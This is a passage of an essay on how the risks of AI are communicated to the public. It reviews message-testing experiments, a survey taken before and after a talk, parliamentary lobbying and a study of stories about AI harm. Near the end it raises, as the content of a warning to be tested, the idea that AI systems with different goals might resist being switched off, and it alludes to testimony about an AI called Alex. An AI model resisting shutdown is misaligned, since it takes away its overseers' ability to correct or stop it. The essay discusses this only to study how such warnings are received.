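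In the other experiment, the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State tested three messages on each of six themes with 1,063 Americans (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). The themes were children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random. Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk did worst.

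This method ranks messages well, since each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average. But the scores are relative, so some message had to come last even if every message would have persuaded people to act. Participants also didn't have to sign or join anything. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to discuss a theme. Without one unpopular message about an AI therapist, the mental health theme's average rose to zero, the middle of the scale. A clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in a similar way.

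Jobs ranked first in the American experiment but much lower in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this may be because people in their focus groups cared about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, and rarely connected the problem with political action. A message can therefore rank first in a comparison without persuading people to sign a petition. Environmental damage, which ranked first in Britain, was not among the American themes.

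Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The experiment did not test these explanations. Avoidance of death is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably also brought death to mind, yet they did better than those about existential risk.

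Their own paper also has a small example of a lost qualifier. In the main text, existential risk ranks fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, but the abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* repeats the abstract in its online summary.

People may respond differently when they hear the argument at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had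 chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the survey measured beliefs, not actions. The result is still a reason to doubt that the subject itself always puts people off. ControlAI likewise persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to sign a statement about extinction after private meetings that allowed time for questions.

Stories can also raise concern about AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a forum post, describes a study its writers ran in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This could explain why Krishnamoorthi told the House about an AI called Alex and a man called Kyle. Named characters hold an audience's attention better than the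 claim that certain means are useful for many different goals.

Public opinion may also help explain the contents of S. 4214. In a Gallup poll that Rogers cites, 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant. By writing a bill about data centers and devoting most of its findings to warnings about jobs, Sanders could link Hinton's estimate of extinction risk to causes that already had wide support. But he had campaigned on workers' pay for decades, and there is no evidence that he or his staff had read either experiment.

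Neither experiment explains why IC3 disappears, because both compared different subjects, such as jobs and extinction, rather than the same warning with and without its reasoning. A better test would give everyone the same warning that people could lose control of AI, and give half of them two more sentences on why systems with different goals might all resist being switched off. If that half signed a petition as often as the others and could better judge which systems a proposed law should cover, campaigners would have little reason to leave the explanation out.
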